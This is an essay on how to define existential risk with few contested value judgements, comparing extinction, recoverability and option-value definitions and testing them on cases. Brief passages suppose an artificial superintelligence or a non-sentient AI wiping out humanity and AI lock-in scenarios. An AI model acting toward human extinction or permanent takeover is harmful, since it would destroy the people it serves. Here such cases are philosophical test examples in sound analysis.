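# Defining existential risk without contested values: extinction, recoverability and option value

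## The standard definitions and where values enter them

An existential risk is, roughly, a risk of an event that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its long-term future. Standard examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and badly programmed artificial intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept in 2002, and a small research field has grown around it. By 2021, philanthropists had given the field's institutions hundreds of millions of dollars, and a report of the UN Secretary General had taken up its ideas (Cremer and Kemp, *Democratising Risk*, 2021).

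Common definitions of existential risk include extinction, which is what many people think of when they hear the term, and also futures in which people survive but humanity falls far short of what it could have been. Anyone who applies such a definition needs a view about what humanity could have been and which of those possibilities were worth having. This is a practical problem for someone drafting a survey question or a statute, since two respondents or two regulators with different values may read the same sentence and think of different events.

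### Risk and catastrophe

An existential risk is the risk that an existential catastrophe will happen, so defining the risk mostly means defining the catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, treats the relation between the two as fairly clear and says the difficulty lies in deciding which events count as existential catastrophes.

Writers still confuse existential risks with existential catastrophes. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* gives the example of a paper on pandemics in which each pandemic arising from a certain kind of research was assumed to have a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Read literally, that is a chance of causing a chance. The intended meaning was presumably that one in ten thousand such pandemics would end in extinction, but readers have to guess.

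A risk can also exist where no catastrophe was ever possible. Before the first atomic bomb was detonated, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, still counts it as an existential risk at the time, because he measures risk by the best estimate available to the people who have to decide.

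### Bostrom's definitions and his four classes

In that paper Bostrom sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal. He defined them as risks whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In a 2013 article he redefined an existential risk as one that threatens either the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that began on Earth or a "permanent and drastic" loss of its potential to develop in desirable ways. The revision added two words that matter here, "premature" and "desirable".

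The 2002 and 2013 papers each set out four classes of catastrophe, and the classes match closely. The 2002 paper measures them against "posthumanity", a stage at which people or their successors have moved well beyond present human capacities. The 2013 paper instead uses "technological maturity", which Cremer and Kemp summarise as the level of technology and resources that allows the highest feasible economic productivity and control over nature.

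| Name in 2002 | Name in 2013 | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Human extinction | Intelligent life from Earth dies out | An engineered virus kills everyone |
| Crunch | Permanent stagnation | People live on but never reach the advanced stage | Civilisation collapses and never recovers, or progress simply stops |
| Shriek | Flawed realisation | The advanced stage arrives in a form that achieves very little of what was possible and desirable | A repressive world government takes lasting control |
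| Whimper | Subsequent ruination | An advanced civilisation arises and later decays | Evolutionary pressure slowly erodes what people valued |

Cremer and Kemp give the example of a society that lives equitably and sustainably for the next billion years without major new technology. They point out that Bostrom's scheme counts this as an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction in a near-future nuclear war. It falls under permanent stagnation, which can happen without anyone doing anything wrong. One of the crunches on Bostrom's 2002 list is "technological arrest", in which the step to a posthuman world proves so difficult that nobody ever manages it.

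Another passage in the 2002 paper supports the opposite conclusion. Bostrom explains that a terminal risk either annihilates its victims or cripples them in ways that radically reduce their chance to live "the sort of life they aspire to". A lifetime prison sentence is terminal for a person in this sense. But the members of the billion-year society may be living the life they aspire to, and if their own aspirations set the standard, it is hard to see how they have been crippled. Their society counts as a catastrophe only if we add that humanity ought to have reached a posthuman or technologically mature future.

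### Loss of expected value, and loss of potential

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, found a different fault in Bostrom's wording. Suppose that a totalitarian regime takes control of the world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escape. If this does not count as an existential catastrophe, the term excludes just the kind of event that people concerned with existential risk want to prevent. If it does count and humanity later escapes, the loss was never permanent, so the label was wrong. They argued that the problem arises because potential is not all or nothing, and proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that "causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value".

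Expected value is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. On this definition the regime's takeover is a catastrophe on the day it happens, because most of the expected value is lost then. If the last hope of escape later disappears, that is a second catastrophe. If humanity escapes and recovers, the takeover is still a catastrophe, and the escape is what Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly increases expected value.

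The definition doesn't specify what is valuable. It uses "value" to mean whatever we care about and want in the world. Much therefore depends on who "we" are, as a hypothetical calculation shows. In it, immediate extinction has a value of 0 and the billion-year society has a value of 1. Humanity today has a one-in-ten chance of reaching a technologically mature future and a nine-in-ten chance of ending up in something like the billion-year society. Then some event permanently removes the first possibility.

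- Someone who rates the mature future at 1,000 sees expected value fall from 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1 = 100.9 to 1. That is a loss of 99%, an existential catastrophe by any reading of "large fraction".
- Someone who rates it at 2 sees a fall from 1.1 to 1, or about 9%. This is a disappointment.
- Someone who rates it at 0.5, because they distrust what such a civilisation would be like, sees a small rise, from 0.95 to 1.

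All three agree on every fact and probability but disagree on axiology, the theory of which outcomes are better than which. Because the definition depends on axiology, they reach different verdicts.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who co-wrote that paper, returned to a definition based on potential in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. He counts nearly complete destruction as well as total destruction. His answer on the billion-year society is conditional. Convergence Analysis quotes him as writing that if our potential greatly exceeds the present state of civilisation, then something that merely locks in the present state, such as an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress, would be an existential catastrophe. He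 compares it to parents who choose not to educate their child: nobody suffers at the time, but the long-term result may be terrible. The comparison will do little to persuade someone who sees the billion-year society as a healthy adult, because it assumes that humanity is still at the stage of a child.

### The words that carry the judgements

The most obvious value-laden term is "desirable". Bostrom wrote in 2002 that we cannot tell which scenarios are "shrieks" without knowing what is desirable, though he thought some would qualify under most reasonable interpretations. He gave the example of the many people alive today who would very much like not to die and to see a posthuman future. If "desirable" gives special weight to them, then even a smooth arrival at that future eighty years from now would be an existential catastrophe, because nearly everyone now living would be dead by then.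 Bostrom called this a profound axiological problem and left it unresolved.

"Potential" here means potential for something good, though the word looks more factual because it seems to refer to whatever humanity is able to do. Humanity is able to build torture camps on other planets, but no one would lament losing that ability. Convergence Analysis makes the value judgment explicit by defining Ord's phrase as the potential to cause morally valuable outcomes. The billion-year society has certainly lost some possibilities, but whether it has lost potential depends on whether they were worth having.

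The definition includes the word "premature" because, as Greaves points out, humanity cannot last forever. The universe will eventually stop supporting life, and an ending of that kind is not the sort of catastrophe that should bear on anyone's decisions. But an end is premature only relative to some idea of a full term. Ord does not count extinction that comes after humanity has fulfilled its potential, which brings back the previous problem. When the billion-year society dies out, one observer will think it ended too early because it had not settled another star, and another will think a billion good years was long enough.

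Even counting extinction as an existential disaster rests on an assumption about value. Bostrom considered the possibility that people would one day become enlightened and collectively stop reproducing. He wrote that this should not count as an existential disaster if it really were better not to exist, and he acknowledged that his category of bangs implicitly assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing.

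The terms "drastic" and "large fraction" don't specify how much potential must be lost. Ord deliberately left his thresholds vague, adding only that very little of our potential remains after any existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can run a replicable risk assessment on such terms. They are right, but a number would solve only half of the problem, because a drafter who writes "at least 90% of potential" still has to define what counts as potential.

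Deciding whose fate is at stake also depends partly on values. Bostrom refers to Earth-originating intelligent life rather than *Homo sapiens* because, as Convergence Analysis quotes him, there is no reason to think that the biological species concept tracks what we have reason to value. Ord's "humanity" likewise includes any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to. "Permanent", by contrast, refers only to duration, although no one living through the event can check whether it applies.

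### The complaint

Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, called Bostrom's definition "thoroughly normative" and contrasted it with the plainer idea of a threat to the existence of our species, which has objective criteria. Torres allowed that being normative is not necessarily a fault. However, no facts can settle a dispute about what "potential" means. For a transhumanist, someone who thinks we should use technology to move beyond present human nature, it involves becoming posthuman and ever-rising productivity. An anarcho-primitivist might instead think people fulfil their potential by returning to hunting and gathering. On that view, the collapse of industrial civilisation could help people fulfil their potential, and even the billion-year society might fall short because it kept too many machines.

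Torres added a case in which the definition fails to count something that nearly everyone fears. Someone uploads the mind of a religious extremist to a computer, and its copies improve themselves until they far surpass us. They kill every human being, then settle the cosmos and live happily. Intelligent life from Earth has survived, and by a transhumanist measure its potential is intact, so under the definition no existential catastrophe has occurred. Torres tentatively proposed defining the threatened group as the current population or any future population that we care about. This fixes the case by making the definition depend explicitly on values, so it helps a drafter only if everyone who will use the definition cares about the same successors.

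Cremer and Kemp, who worked at two of the field's research centres, in Oxford and Cambridge, argue that a "techno-utopian approach" lies behind the influential definitions. It combines transhumanism with total utilitarianism, on which we should maximise the sum of well-being across everyone who ever lives, and with strong longtermism, on which the effects of our choices on the far future can outweigh everything else. Few people hold all three views. Yet researchers in the field discuss the fate of all of humanity and advise governments, and Cremer and Kemp call it undemocratic to tie such a subject to "a niche belief system". They argue that relying on one unrepresentative view is risky while moral questions remain so uncertain, but they do not claim that this shows the view to be false.

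Cremer and Kemp's evidence about how rare these views are is fairly thin. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association in which 90% of the 760 respondents were male. Neither survey measures what the public thinks about the long-term future, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist premises if asked. They also report surveys that found some support, depending on context, for bringing additional people into existence.

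The billion-year society is a stronger example, because it gives readers pause without the need for a survey. They say that Bostrom's scheme morally equates this society with extinction by nuclear war, and that many people would find this unintuitive. Even here they overstate slightly, since two events in the same category need not be equally bad, just as two felonies need not be. But the scheme does imply that both are bad enough to pass the same very high bar, which is enough for most of their argument. A government that adopts a definition under which a billion years of fair and sustainable life is something to prevent has taken a side on technological progress, knowingly or not.

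### The defenders' reply

The natural reply to critics who see a doctrine of value in these definitions is that the definitions leave value unspecified. Ord wrote that he was making "a deliberate choice" not to define how the set of possible futures determines our potential. He suggests that humanity should first bring existential risk down to a low level, which he calls existential security, and only then undertake a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what humanity's potential is. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also leave "value" open, so a Buddhist and a utilitarian can both use their definition with different accounts of value. They also observe that all of the definitions often agree on whether something is an existential risk. Bostrom thought a crunch much less probable than a bang, so on his 2002 view the disputed class accounts for little of the total danger.

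Cremer and Kemp grant that the later definitions are more value-agnostic than Bostrom's, at least in theory, and that almost no one would want to live in certain futures, such as a nuclear winter. But they object to securing our potential before defining it, because we cannot tell whether it is safe until we have said what it is. Reducing risks also forces choices between values. Slowing technology down, for example, looks dangerous to a transhumanist but prudent to someone else. Cremer and Kemp also argue that in practice "potential" does not stay undefined. The last chapter of *The Precipice* dwells on expansion into space, and the book treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe without explaining why agriculture would bring us closer to our potential. They do see an advantage in Bostrom's older wording, since readers can more easily reject or correct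 for a commitment that is stated openly.

The reply does answer the charge that these definitions assert utilitarianism, because they don't. In the book version of *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) say that defining existential risk by loss of value "invariably" ties the field to one group's value system. That is too strong for the bare wording, which leaves value unspecified. It is about right for the wording in use, because someone has to specify what is valuable before anyone can estimate a probability. If survey respondents each do this privately, the average of their answers combines estimates for different events. If the organisers do it for them, the organisers' values decide what counts. A philosopher exploring the concept can accept the first problem, but a regulator probably can't accept either.

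### Three ways to take most of the values out

This is the reason to consider value-minimal definitions, which rely on as few contested value judgements as possible. The idea has some support on both sides of the dispute. Cremer and Kemp want to separate the analysis of risks from the ethics of possible futures, and Greaves discusses whether more purely descriptive terms could define the concept. The definitions fall into three main families. An extinction-only definition counts only human extinction, suitably specified, so it excludes the billion-year society. A recoverability definition counts a fall below some stated level from which humanity never recovers. It also excludes that society, provided that the stated level is no higher than the one at which its members live. An option-value definition counts the permanent loss of humanity's ability to reflect on its aims and change course.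 Whether it includes the billion-year society depends on whether the people there could still take up new technology if they came to want it.

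## Deciding what kind of neutrality a definition needs

A drafter who chooses one of these families because it is more neutral should first decide what "neutral" is supposed to mean. People use the word for at least three properties of a definition:

- Neutral wording: the text contains no evaluative word such as "good", "desirable" or "flourishing". This is what makes a definition purely descriptive.
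- Neutral verdicts: people who agree on the facts of a case but hold different axiologies also agree on whether the case counts.
- Neutrality about badness: someone can apply the definition to an event without presuming that the event is bad.

The phrase "human extinction" is neutrally worded, but people can still disagree about when it applies. In 2015, readers of Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued about this in an online thread. One commenter would have called Armageddon an extinction. Another replied that Christians wouldn't, since they expect eternal life afterwards, and that uploading every human mind to a computer wouldn't be extinction either. The two could have agreed on every physical event and still disagreed about whether humanity had ended, at least partly because they had different views about which kinds of survival matter. One of the paper's authors also agreed in the thread that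 a simple extinction definition "dodges" any dependence on moral frameworks. This is mostly true, but only once the drafter has specified what has to die out.

A definition can also give neutral verdicts when its wording is evaluative. Suppose a definition covers any event after which everyone leads a terrible life of constant hunger, pain and fear. "Terrible" is an evaluative word, but hardly anyone would dispute its use here. The philosopher of science Alexandrova gives another example in *Can the science of well-being be objective?* Good measures of child well-being are meant to capture the conditions that help children grow up happier, healthier and better connected to others. She hopes such measures are acceptable on all the major theories of well-being that people in contemporary Western societies hold, even though "well-being" is plainly value-laden.

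A definition can be neutral about badness without having the other two kinds of neutrality. Suppose an "existential turning point" is defined as any event that greatly changes the expected value of humanity's future, for better or worse. Calling an event a turning point doesn't imply that it is good or bad. But the definition relies on the word "value", so people with different theories of value will disagree about which events qualify.

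No definition of "existential catastrophe" can be fully neutral in this last sense, because "catastrophe" is an evaluative word. This matters even for extinction. Greaves lists several reasons why people doubt that premature extinction would be enormously bad, or bad at all. It is unclear how bad extinction would be on "person-affecting" views, which roughly hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Views that give strong priority to reducing suffering may not support the conclusion that extinction would be bad. And some people think that humans do so much harm to other species that our early extinction would be an improvement. People with these views can agree that the last human being has died and still object to the word "catastrophe". A survey can avoid the problem by asking about "the death of every human being" without the label. A law against existential catastrophes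 can't avoid it as easily, since its purpose is to prevent them.

Evaluative definitions have a related problem. Greaves uses premature extinction as a benchmark, so an event counts if it is nearly as bad or worse. She notes that this identifies very bad events only if extinction is very bad. Someone who thinks extinction would be only mildly bad would need a different benchmark, although they may well agree that a permanent global tyranny should count.

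### Greaves on purely descriptive definitions

In a short section on definitions that use no evaluative concepts, Greaves says that we discuss existential catastrophes because they would be so bad. It doesn't follow that the definition has to mention badness. Doctors study heart attacks because they are bad for people, but they can define a heart attack by what happens to the heart muscle.

She says the only existing definitions of this kind are based on premature extinction, and she considers them too narrow. Even these may not qualify unless the drafter replaces "premature" with a date, because the word implies some view of what a full term would be.

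Cotton-Barratt and Ord both suggested to Greaves in correspondence that a purely descriptive definition might have some advantages, and she considers two. First, some settings, especially scientific ones, discourage openly evaluative language, so a descriptive definition might make existential risk easier to discuss there. Second, descriptive and evaluative definitions behave differently when people disagree about values. She is not convinced that either consideration favours a descriptive definition in the end.

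For scientific discussion, she thinks the natural move is to let the concept of existential catastrophe stay evaluative. Researchers can use it to decide which possible events deserve attention, such as her example of lock-in scenarios involving artificial intelligence, and then analyse those events separately in less loaded terms. This would work well for a research programme, which can study nuclear winter and permanent dictatorship as separate topics without settling what they have in common. It is less helpful to someone drafting a statute with a single threshold. It also concedes a good deal to those who want a descriptive definition, because researchers will need descriptive definitions of the separate events.

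Greaves argues that under a descriptive definition, people with different values may agree on which events are existential catastrophes but disagree about how bad such a catastrophe would be, if it is bad at all. Under an evaluative definition, they may agree about how bad an existential catastrophe is but disagree about which events qualify. She doesn't find either situation clearly better for useful discussion.

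That may be right for discussion among philosophers, who can learn a lot by arguing about which futures would be terrible. It seems wrong for most of a drafter's purposes, because probability estimates are comparable only if they refer to the same event. Two survey respondents might agree on all the relevant facts. Both think there is a 2% chance that everyone dies this century, a 3% chance that civilisation collapses for good instead, and a 5% chance that humanity settles into a permanent but contented technological plateau. The survey asks them for the probability of an event that destroys most of the future's value.

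- The first respondent thinks that the plateau would waste nearly everything, and answers 10%.
- The second would be happy with the plateau, and answers 5%.

The average is 7.5%, but neither respondent believes that any particular outcome has that probability. If the question had been about death or permanent collapse, both would have answered 5%, and a second question could have covered how bad each outcome would be. A regulator has an even stronger reason to want agreement on events, because a duty to report existential risks would be hard to enforce against a company that sincerely holds unusual views about what is valuable.

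### How a descriptive definition inherits its author's beliefs

Greaves sees one general reason to make a definition more descriptive. Someone starts with an evaluative definition, asks which real cases fall under it, and then replaces or supplements the evaluative language with a description that they believe picks out the important ones. The result is usually narrower and helps people to focus. But it defines a different concept, and how near that is to the original depends on the author's values and factual beliefs. Someone with other beliefs may think the two are far apart.

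In one of Greaves's examples of a non-extinction catastrophe, extreme climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support, without bringing extinction forward. A drafter who believes that total well-being is what counts may see "world population stays below one billion forever" as a good descriptive substitute for a great loss of value. Someone who cares about how well people live, and not about how many there are, might see no great loss in a smaller population that lives comfortably. They would agree that the condition had been met but, given their values, would not see why it had been chosen.

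Factual beliefs can have the same effect. Vasco Grilo, in a 2024 commentary on Greaves, argued that human extinction usually wouldn't be an existential catastrophe because another intelligent, sentient species would probably evolve. For a repeat of the mass extinction of 66 million years ago in which all humans die, he assumed that such a species would take 132 million years to appear on average, with exponentially distributed waiting times, and that the Earth would stay habitable for another billion years. The chance that none appears in time is then e^(−1000/132), or about 0.05%. The 132 million years is little better than a guess, since he gets it by doubling the time since the last such extinction. But if he is even roughly right, "human extinction" is a poor substitute for "loss of most of the future's value" in the case of asteroids. In a paper Grilo quotes, Greaves and the philosopher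 William MacAskill say the chance that humanity would re-evolve is tiny, so for her the substitute is much closer. She and Grilo could disagree about this even if they had exactly the same values.

Greaves illustrates this with the requirement that the loss be permanent. She imagines a powerful sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all their lives. They leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 everything returns to normal. If there are enough victims, the loss of expected value is as great as in extinction. A permanence condition would exclude this case, and she thinks we may want to exclude it, because the events people really worry about depress welfare for the rest of humanity's existence. That is a factual belief about which dangers are realistic. The condition would also exclude such a burst of suffering for someone who took it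 seriously as a danger.

Greaves's argument shows that nobody can write a value-minimal definition without relying on values, so neutral verdicts don't make the choice of definition neutral. But all three kinds of neutrality are properties of the finished text and its name, and a text can have them whatever its author's values. A speed limit of 30 miles per hour reflects a judgement about how many deaths are acceptable for the sake of convenience, yet two police officers who disagree about that judgement can still agree on whether a car broke the limit. In the same way, a definition can produce neutral verdicts even if a committed utilitarian chose it.

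A more radical view is that the whole project is mistaken. *Thick Concepts in Practice* (2009), a doctoral thesis about risk and safety, argues that the descriptive and evaluative aspects of such concepts must be understood as a whole. If so, no purely descriptive definition will match "existential catastrophe" exactly. A drafter can accept this, since a close approximation is good enough for most purposes, provided that people know it is an approximation.

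Philosophers of science have debated a similar problem in other fields. Alexandrova calls an empirical hypothesis about causes or correlations a "mixed claim" if the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is a mixed claim because researchers had to decide what counts as well-being before they could measure it. "Engineered pandemics pose a greater existential risk than asteroids" is also a mixed claim, at least on the standard definitions of existential risk.

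One remedy, which Alexandrova draws from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, is to make such claims conditional. Nagel distinguished appraising something by an ideal one endorses from estimating how far it has the features the ideal calls for. Researchers can make the estimate without endorsing the ideal. For example, they can report that if well-being is life satisfaction, then long commutes are associated with less of it. A value-minimal definition can work in the same way. A forecaster can estimate how probable an existential catastrophe is if the term means the death of every human being, without agreeing that it should mean that.

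Alexandrova objects that this only moves the value judgement somewhere else, because someone still has to choose what follows the "if". She considers three ways to avoid the choice:

- Researchers could use the concept of the community that they study, but the members of a community disagree.
- They could study every concept, but there are far too many, including well-being as knowledge of God.
- They could leave values to philosophers or democratic decision-makers, but value judgements keep coming up throughout the research. She adds that scientists often learn about values from facts. Developmental psychologists consider attachment crucial to child well-being because they know what institutions do to orphans.

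The last point is plausible for existential risk. A team that studies permanent collapse will have to decide whether a society that regains electricity but reintroduces slavery has recovered. The original definition may not cover this, and the team can't return to parliament every time such a question comes up.

In *Values in science*, Peters (2020) defends conditional claims against these objections. Researchers can use the concept that most people in a community accept, or report how many people accept it. They might also pick a concept because no one has investigated it yet. If officials choose the concept, those who do their job properly will listen to scientists who have relevant knowledge about values. Alexandrova worries that scientists may impose values on people who have good reasons to reject them, and may fail to notice their own value judgements. Peters argues that conditional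 claims protect against both dangers. If every finding includes its definition, readers can see the value judgement and disagree with it.

Peters seems right about findings that are reported with their definitions. But people can easily repeat a figure such as "a 5% existential risk" without the definition it depends on, and each reader then supplies their own. A precise definition may even make the value judgement harder to see. In *Is Well-being a Number?*, Alexandrova warns that psychological measurement is an attempt to turn a philosophical problem into a technical one, which hides the values involved. A definition that specifies "fewer than 10,000 survivors for 500 years" could hide values in the same way.

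Laws are harder to defend in this way, because they bind people who never accepted the premise. Peters allows that a small scientific elite could do perfectly objective research on an obscure theory of well-being and still deserve moral criticism. Legislators who adopted an obscure definition of catastrophe would deserve at least as much criticism.

Alexandrova proposes a procedure with three rules. Researchers should state the values their measures presuppose, check whether the result stays the same when people disagree about those values, and consult the relevant parties if it doesn't. She cites the UK Office for National Statistics, which between 2010 and 2012 asked the public what a measure of national well-being should include. The office settled on a mix of subjective indicators, such as life satisfaction, and objective ones, such as life expectancy.

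The second rule requires more than neutral verdicts. A measure of child well-being meets it if people with different theories of well-being can all accept it as a measure of what they care about. People with very different values can agree on whether every human being has died, but many of them won't accept extinction as a full account of what they fear. So even if a definition gives neutral verdicts, its drafter still has to ask what it leaves out.

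### Four criteria for a definition

The first criterion is neutrality. For most purposes, neutral verdicts matter more than neutral wording or neutrality about badness. Neutral wording is mainly a means to neutral verdicts, and deserves priority only where readers will reject a text for containing evaluative words, as some scientific audiences might. Neutrality about badness is worth seeking when the people using the definition seriously disagree about whether the event would be bad, and it usually requires a different name for the event.

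Coverage is the share of widely feared outcomes that a definition includes. It depends on values, because what people fear depends on what they value. But a drafter can treat what people fear as an empirical question and ask them, in the spirit of Peters's suggestion that researchers report how many people accept a concept. The drafter also has to decide how to measure the share. A definition that includes four out of five feared outcomes has poor coverage if the fifth is much more probable than the rest, and people will disagree about the probabilities too.

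A good definition should also have few false positives, which are outcomes that it counts although many people would not see them as catastrophes. Greaves discusses an extreme example, in which an existential catastrophe is defined as any event that in fact brings about the loss of most of the future's value. Helping someone across the road could then be one, because it might change who is later born, and one of those people might become a permanent dictator. She notes that this needn't be a serious problem in theory, because nobody could have foreseen the effect and so nobody has a reason to spend money preventing it. False positives matter more in a law, where a company might have to report research that could lead to a future most people would welcome.

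The remaining criterion is that the definition should be resolvable, meaning that observers could agree whether its conditions have been met. This is easy to confuse with having neutral verdicts, which means that people with different values would give the same answer if they knew all the facts. Resolvability depends on whether anyone could find out those facts. The condition "No human society will ever again build a steam engine" would give neutral verdicts, but nobody could confirm it while people still existed.

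Greaves describes a trade-off between making a definition more informative and keeping it simple and broadly applicable. She mentions, for example, requiring that a catastrophe result from badly managed new technology. This would exclude some false positives, such as a slow natural decline that nobody could have prevented, but it would also exclude asteroid impacts, which many people fear.

### Test cases

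It helps to test each definition on the same cases. The facts below are stipulated, including facts about the future that nobody could know at the time, so any remaining disagreement comes from people's values or from the definition.

- Sudden extinction: a disease kills every human being within a year, and humanity leaves no successors of any kind.
- Replacement by descendants of another kind: *Homo sapiens* disappears, but intelligent, sentient beings that evolved from people or that people created carry on.
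- Extinction by universal free choice: everyone decides, with full information and under no pressure, not to have children. The last person dies of old age.
- Permanent subsistence after collapse: a war or pandemic destroys industrial civilisation. The survivors' descendants live at subsistence level until the species ends, and advanced technology never returns.
- Permanent tyranny: a world government takes power, treats nearly everyone brutally, and remains in control for as long as humanity exists.
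- Contented technological plateau: this is the billion-year society, in which people live fairly and sustainably without major new technology.
- Unbreakable ban on slavery: humanity abolishes slavery in a way that no later generation can reverse. Everything else remains open to change.
- Short burst of astronomical suffering: this is Greaves's sadist, whose victims outnumber everyone expected to live after 2200.

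Sudden extinction, permanent subsistence and permanent tyranny mainly test whether a definition covers outcomes that many people fear. The ban on slavery tests for false positives. Nearly everyone would welcome this lock-in, but a definition that counts every permanent loss of choice would wrongly class it as a catastrophe. Replacement, universal free choice and the contented plateau are harder because thoughtful people disagree about whether they would be catastrophes. In the 2015 thread on Cotton-Barratt and Ord, one commenter wrote that "we normally want to include" a trajectory that stops further progress, even if it involves good lives for billions of people. Many people outside that discussion would want to exclude it. A drafter can't satisfy both groups, but can at least make sure that they read the definition the same way.

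The short burst of suffering shouldn't carry much weight as a test of coverage, because Greaves herself calls it unrealistic. It is more useful for checking whether a drafter knows what "permanent" means, since Greaves points out that the word has two readings here. On one reading, the loss is permanent because it will always be true that the sadist destroyed a large fraction of the value that people in the 2020s could have expected from the future. On the other, it isn't permanent, because people in 2250 can expect as much from their own future as they could have without the sadist. A definition that requires permanent loss should specify which reading applies.

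## Defining existential risk as human extinction

Congress adopted an extinction-only definition in December 2022 in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and asteroid impacts. Section 821(5) of Title 6 of the U.S. Code defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction".

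"Potential" here just means possibility, so the wording contains no evaluative term. Congress didn't define "human" or "extinction", set a minimum number of survivors, or require the extinction to come early. A time frame appears only in the U.S. Code's *Report required* section, which calls for expert estimates of the risk "in the next 30 years".

The phrase "an outcome that would result in" affects which events count within the 30 years. Suppose a virus sterilises everyone five years from now. The last people might live for another century, but on a natural reading the sterilisation counts because it is itself an outcome that would result in extinction. It would not count if Congress had asked whether humanity would be extinct within 30 years.

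Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), at the American research organisation RAND, listed several ways to interpret human extinction in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. On some accounts humanity is extinct only when no one is left, but some researchers draw the line at 5,000 survivors. People also disagree about who counts as part of humanity. Future people might live entirely underground or on another planet, lose their free will to some manipulative force, or upload their minds to a computer. Some would say that humanity had continued, because these beings would descend from us or owe their existence to us. Others would say that it had ended, because they think humanity requires its home planet, the ability to do meaningful things, or bodily life in a recognisably human culture.

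The RAND team accommodated all these readings by interpreting existential risk to include effects on well-being and institutional stability as well as deaths. This is reasonable for emergency planners, who would care about such effects anyway. But it doesn't settle the original question, since measuring institutional stability can't tell us whether a world of uploaded minds contains any human beings. It also makes the term broader than it is in the text Congress passed. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Willis and colleagues describe existential risk as involving a "permanent, unrecoverable end of human potential", which is close to Bostrom's definition. Drafters who want a definition to remain limited to extinction should answer the open questions in the definition itself, because otherwise its interpreters will answer them.

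### Whose extinction counts

Greaves begins with about the simplest definition possible, that an event is an existential catastrophe if and only if it is the extinction of the human species. Finneron-Burns notes in *‘Humanity’* that one advantage of thinking of humanity as a species is that people can easily tell when it has gone extinct. Humanity ends when the last member of *Homo sapiens* dies, just as the dodo went extinct when the last dodo died.

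Greaves objects that this definition lacks the word "premature" and relies on species membership, which she doesn't think is what matters. If our descendants slowly evolved until biologists classed them as a new species, this would count as a catastrophe under the definition even though nothing bad had happened to anyone. She also thinks it needn't be a catastrophe if something else replaced us, whether we created it or it evolved from a competing species, so long as it had the properties that make humans special.

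She takes these properties to be sentience and intelligence. Humans have a greater capacity for well-being than most animals, and our intelligence has let us develop technology that greatly increased our numbers and living standards and might one day take us to other planets. So she tries "intelligent and sentient life on Earth". But people might leave an uninhabitable Earth and live equally well elsewhere, and she thinks physical location has no moral importance in itself. Still, the end of life from Earth would be no less of a loss if unrelated aliens survived. Her second definition is therefore "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

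Each repair brings a value judgement back in:

- "Intelligent" and "sentient" reflect a view about why humans matter. Someone who values people as moral agents, or as members of a family that includes their own grandchildren, would choose other properties.
- "Earth-originating" replaces "on Earth" because location supposedly doesn't matter. People who think that humanity needs its home planet, as in one of the RAND readings, would object.
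- "Premature" requires a view about how long humanity ought to last.

The second definition is also harder to apply. Chimpanzees and elephants are sentient and fairly intelligent, so if they count, a disease that killed every human would leave plenty of intelligent, sentient life from Earth. Greaves clearly has something closer to human abilities in mind, but a statute would have to specify how close. Biologists also have no agreed test for whether a machine is sentient, though they could agree on whether a creature belonged to *Homo sapiens*.

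Even after these repairs, the definition doesn't quite match Greaves's own values. In a footnote, she explains that the more fundamental aim is for large numbers of beings with high welfare to exist throughout the long future. A non-sentient artificial intelligence might wipe us out and then create such beings, and she says this needn't be an existential catastrophe. But if the beings were happy and not very clever, like contented cattle, her second definition would still count the event as an existential catastrophe.

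### Whether successors count as survival

It helps to have separate names for an extinction that leaves nothing behind and one in which something takes our place. Writing in Salon (2023), Torres claimed that humanity could undergo at least six distinct types of extinction, and defined three of them:

- Terminal extinction: *Homo sapiens* dies out forever.
- Final extinction: *Homo sapiens* dies out forever and leaves no successors.
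- Normative extinction: we have successors, but they lack some attribute or capacity.

If machines replaced us, that would be terminal extinction whatever the machines were like, but it wouldn't be final extinction if they counted as our successors. Whether it was normative extinction would depend on what they lacked and whether that mattered. Many people would think humanity had ended if the machines were unconscious, but fewer would think so if they were conscious and had no sense of humour. Normative extinction is the least neutral of the three concepts because someone has to decide which attributes are essential.

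The word "forever" causes a smaller problem, because no observer could ever establish that a species will not come back. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, avoids this with a minimal definition, under which human extinction has occurred if humans existed at one time and none exist at some later time. If machines revived our species from frozen embryos a thousand years after the last person died, there would have been an extinction in the minimal sense but not a terminal one. The minimal definition is probably better for a drafter.

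Torres also warns that people who say "We should avoid human extinction" may agree only superficially. In the paper that Grilo quoted, Greaves and MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants with at least comparable moral status, including non-biological ones. Suppose an artificial superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person, kills everyone on Earth. If it counts as our descendant and has the required moral status, humans have not gone extinct in this sense. Torres says the event would be more like genocide than "omnicide", the murder of everyone. One person might want to avoid human extinction to protect our species, while another who uses the same words is working to replace it.

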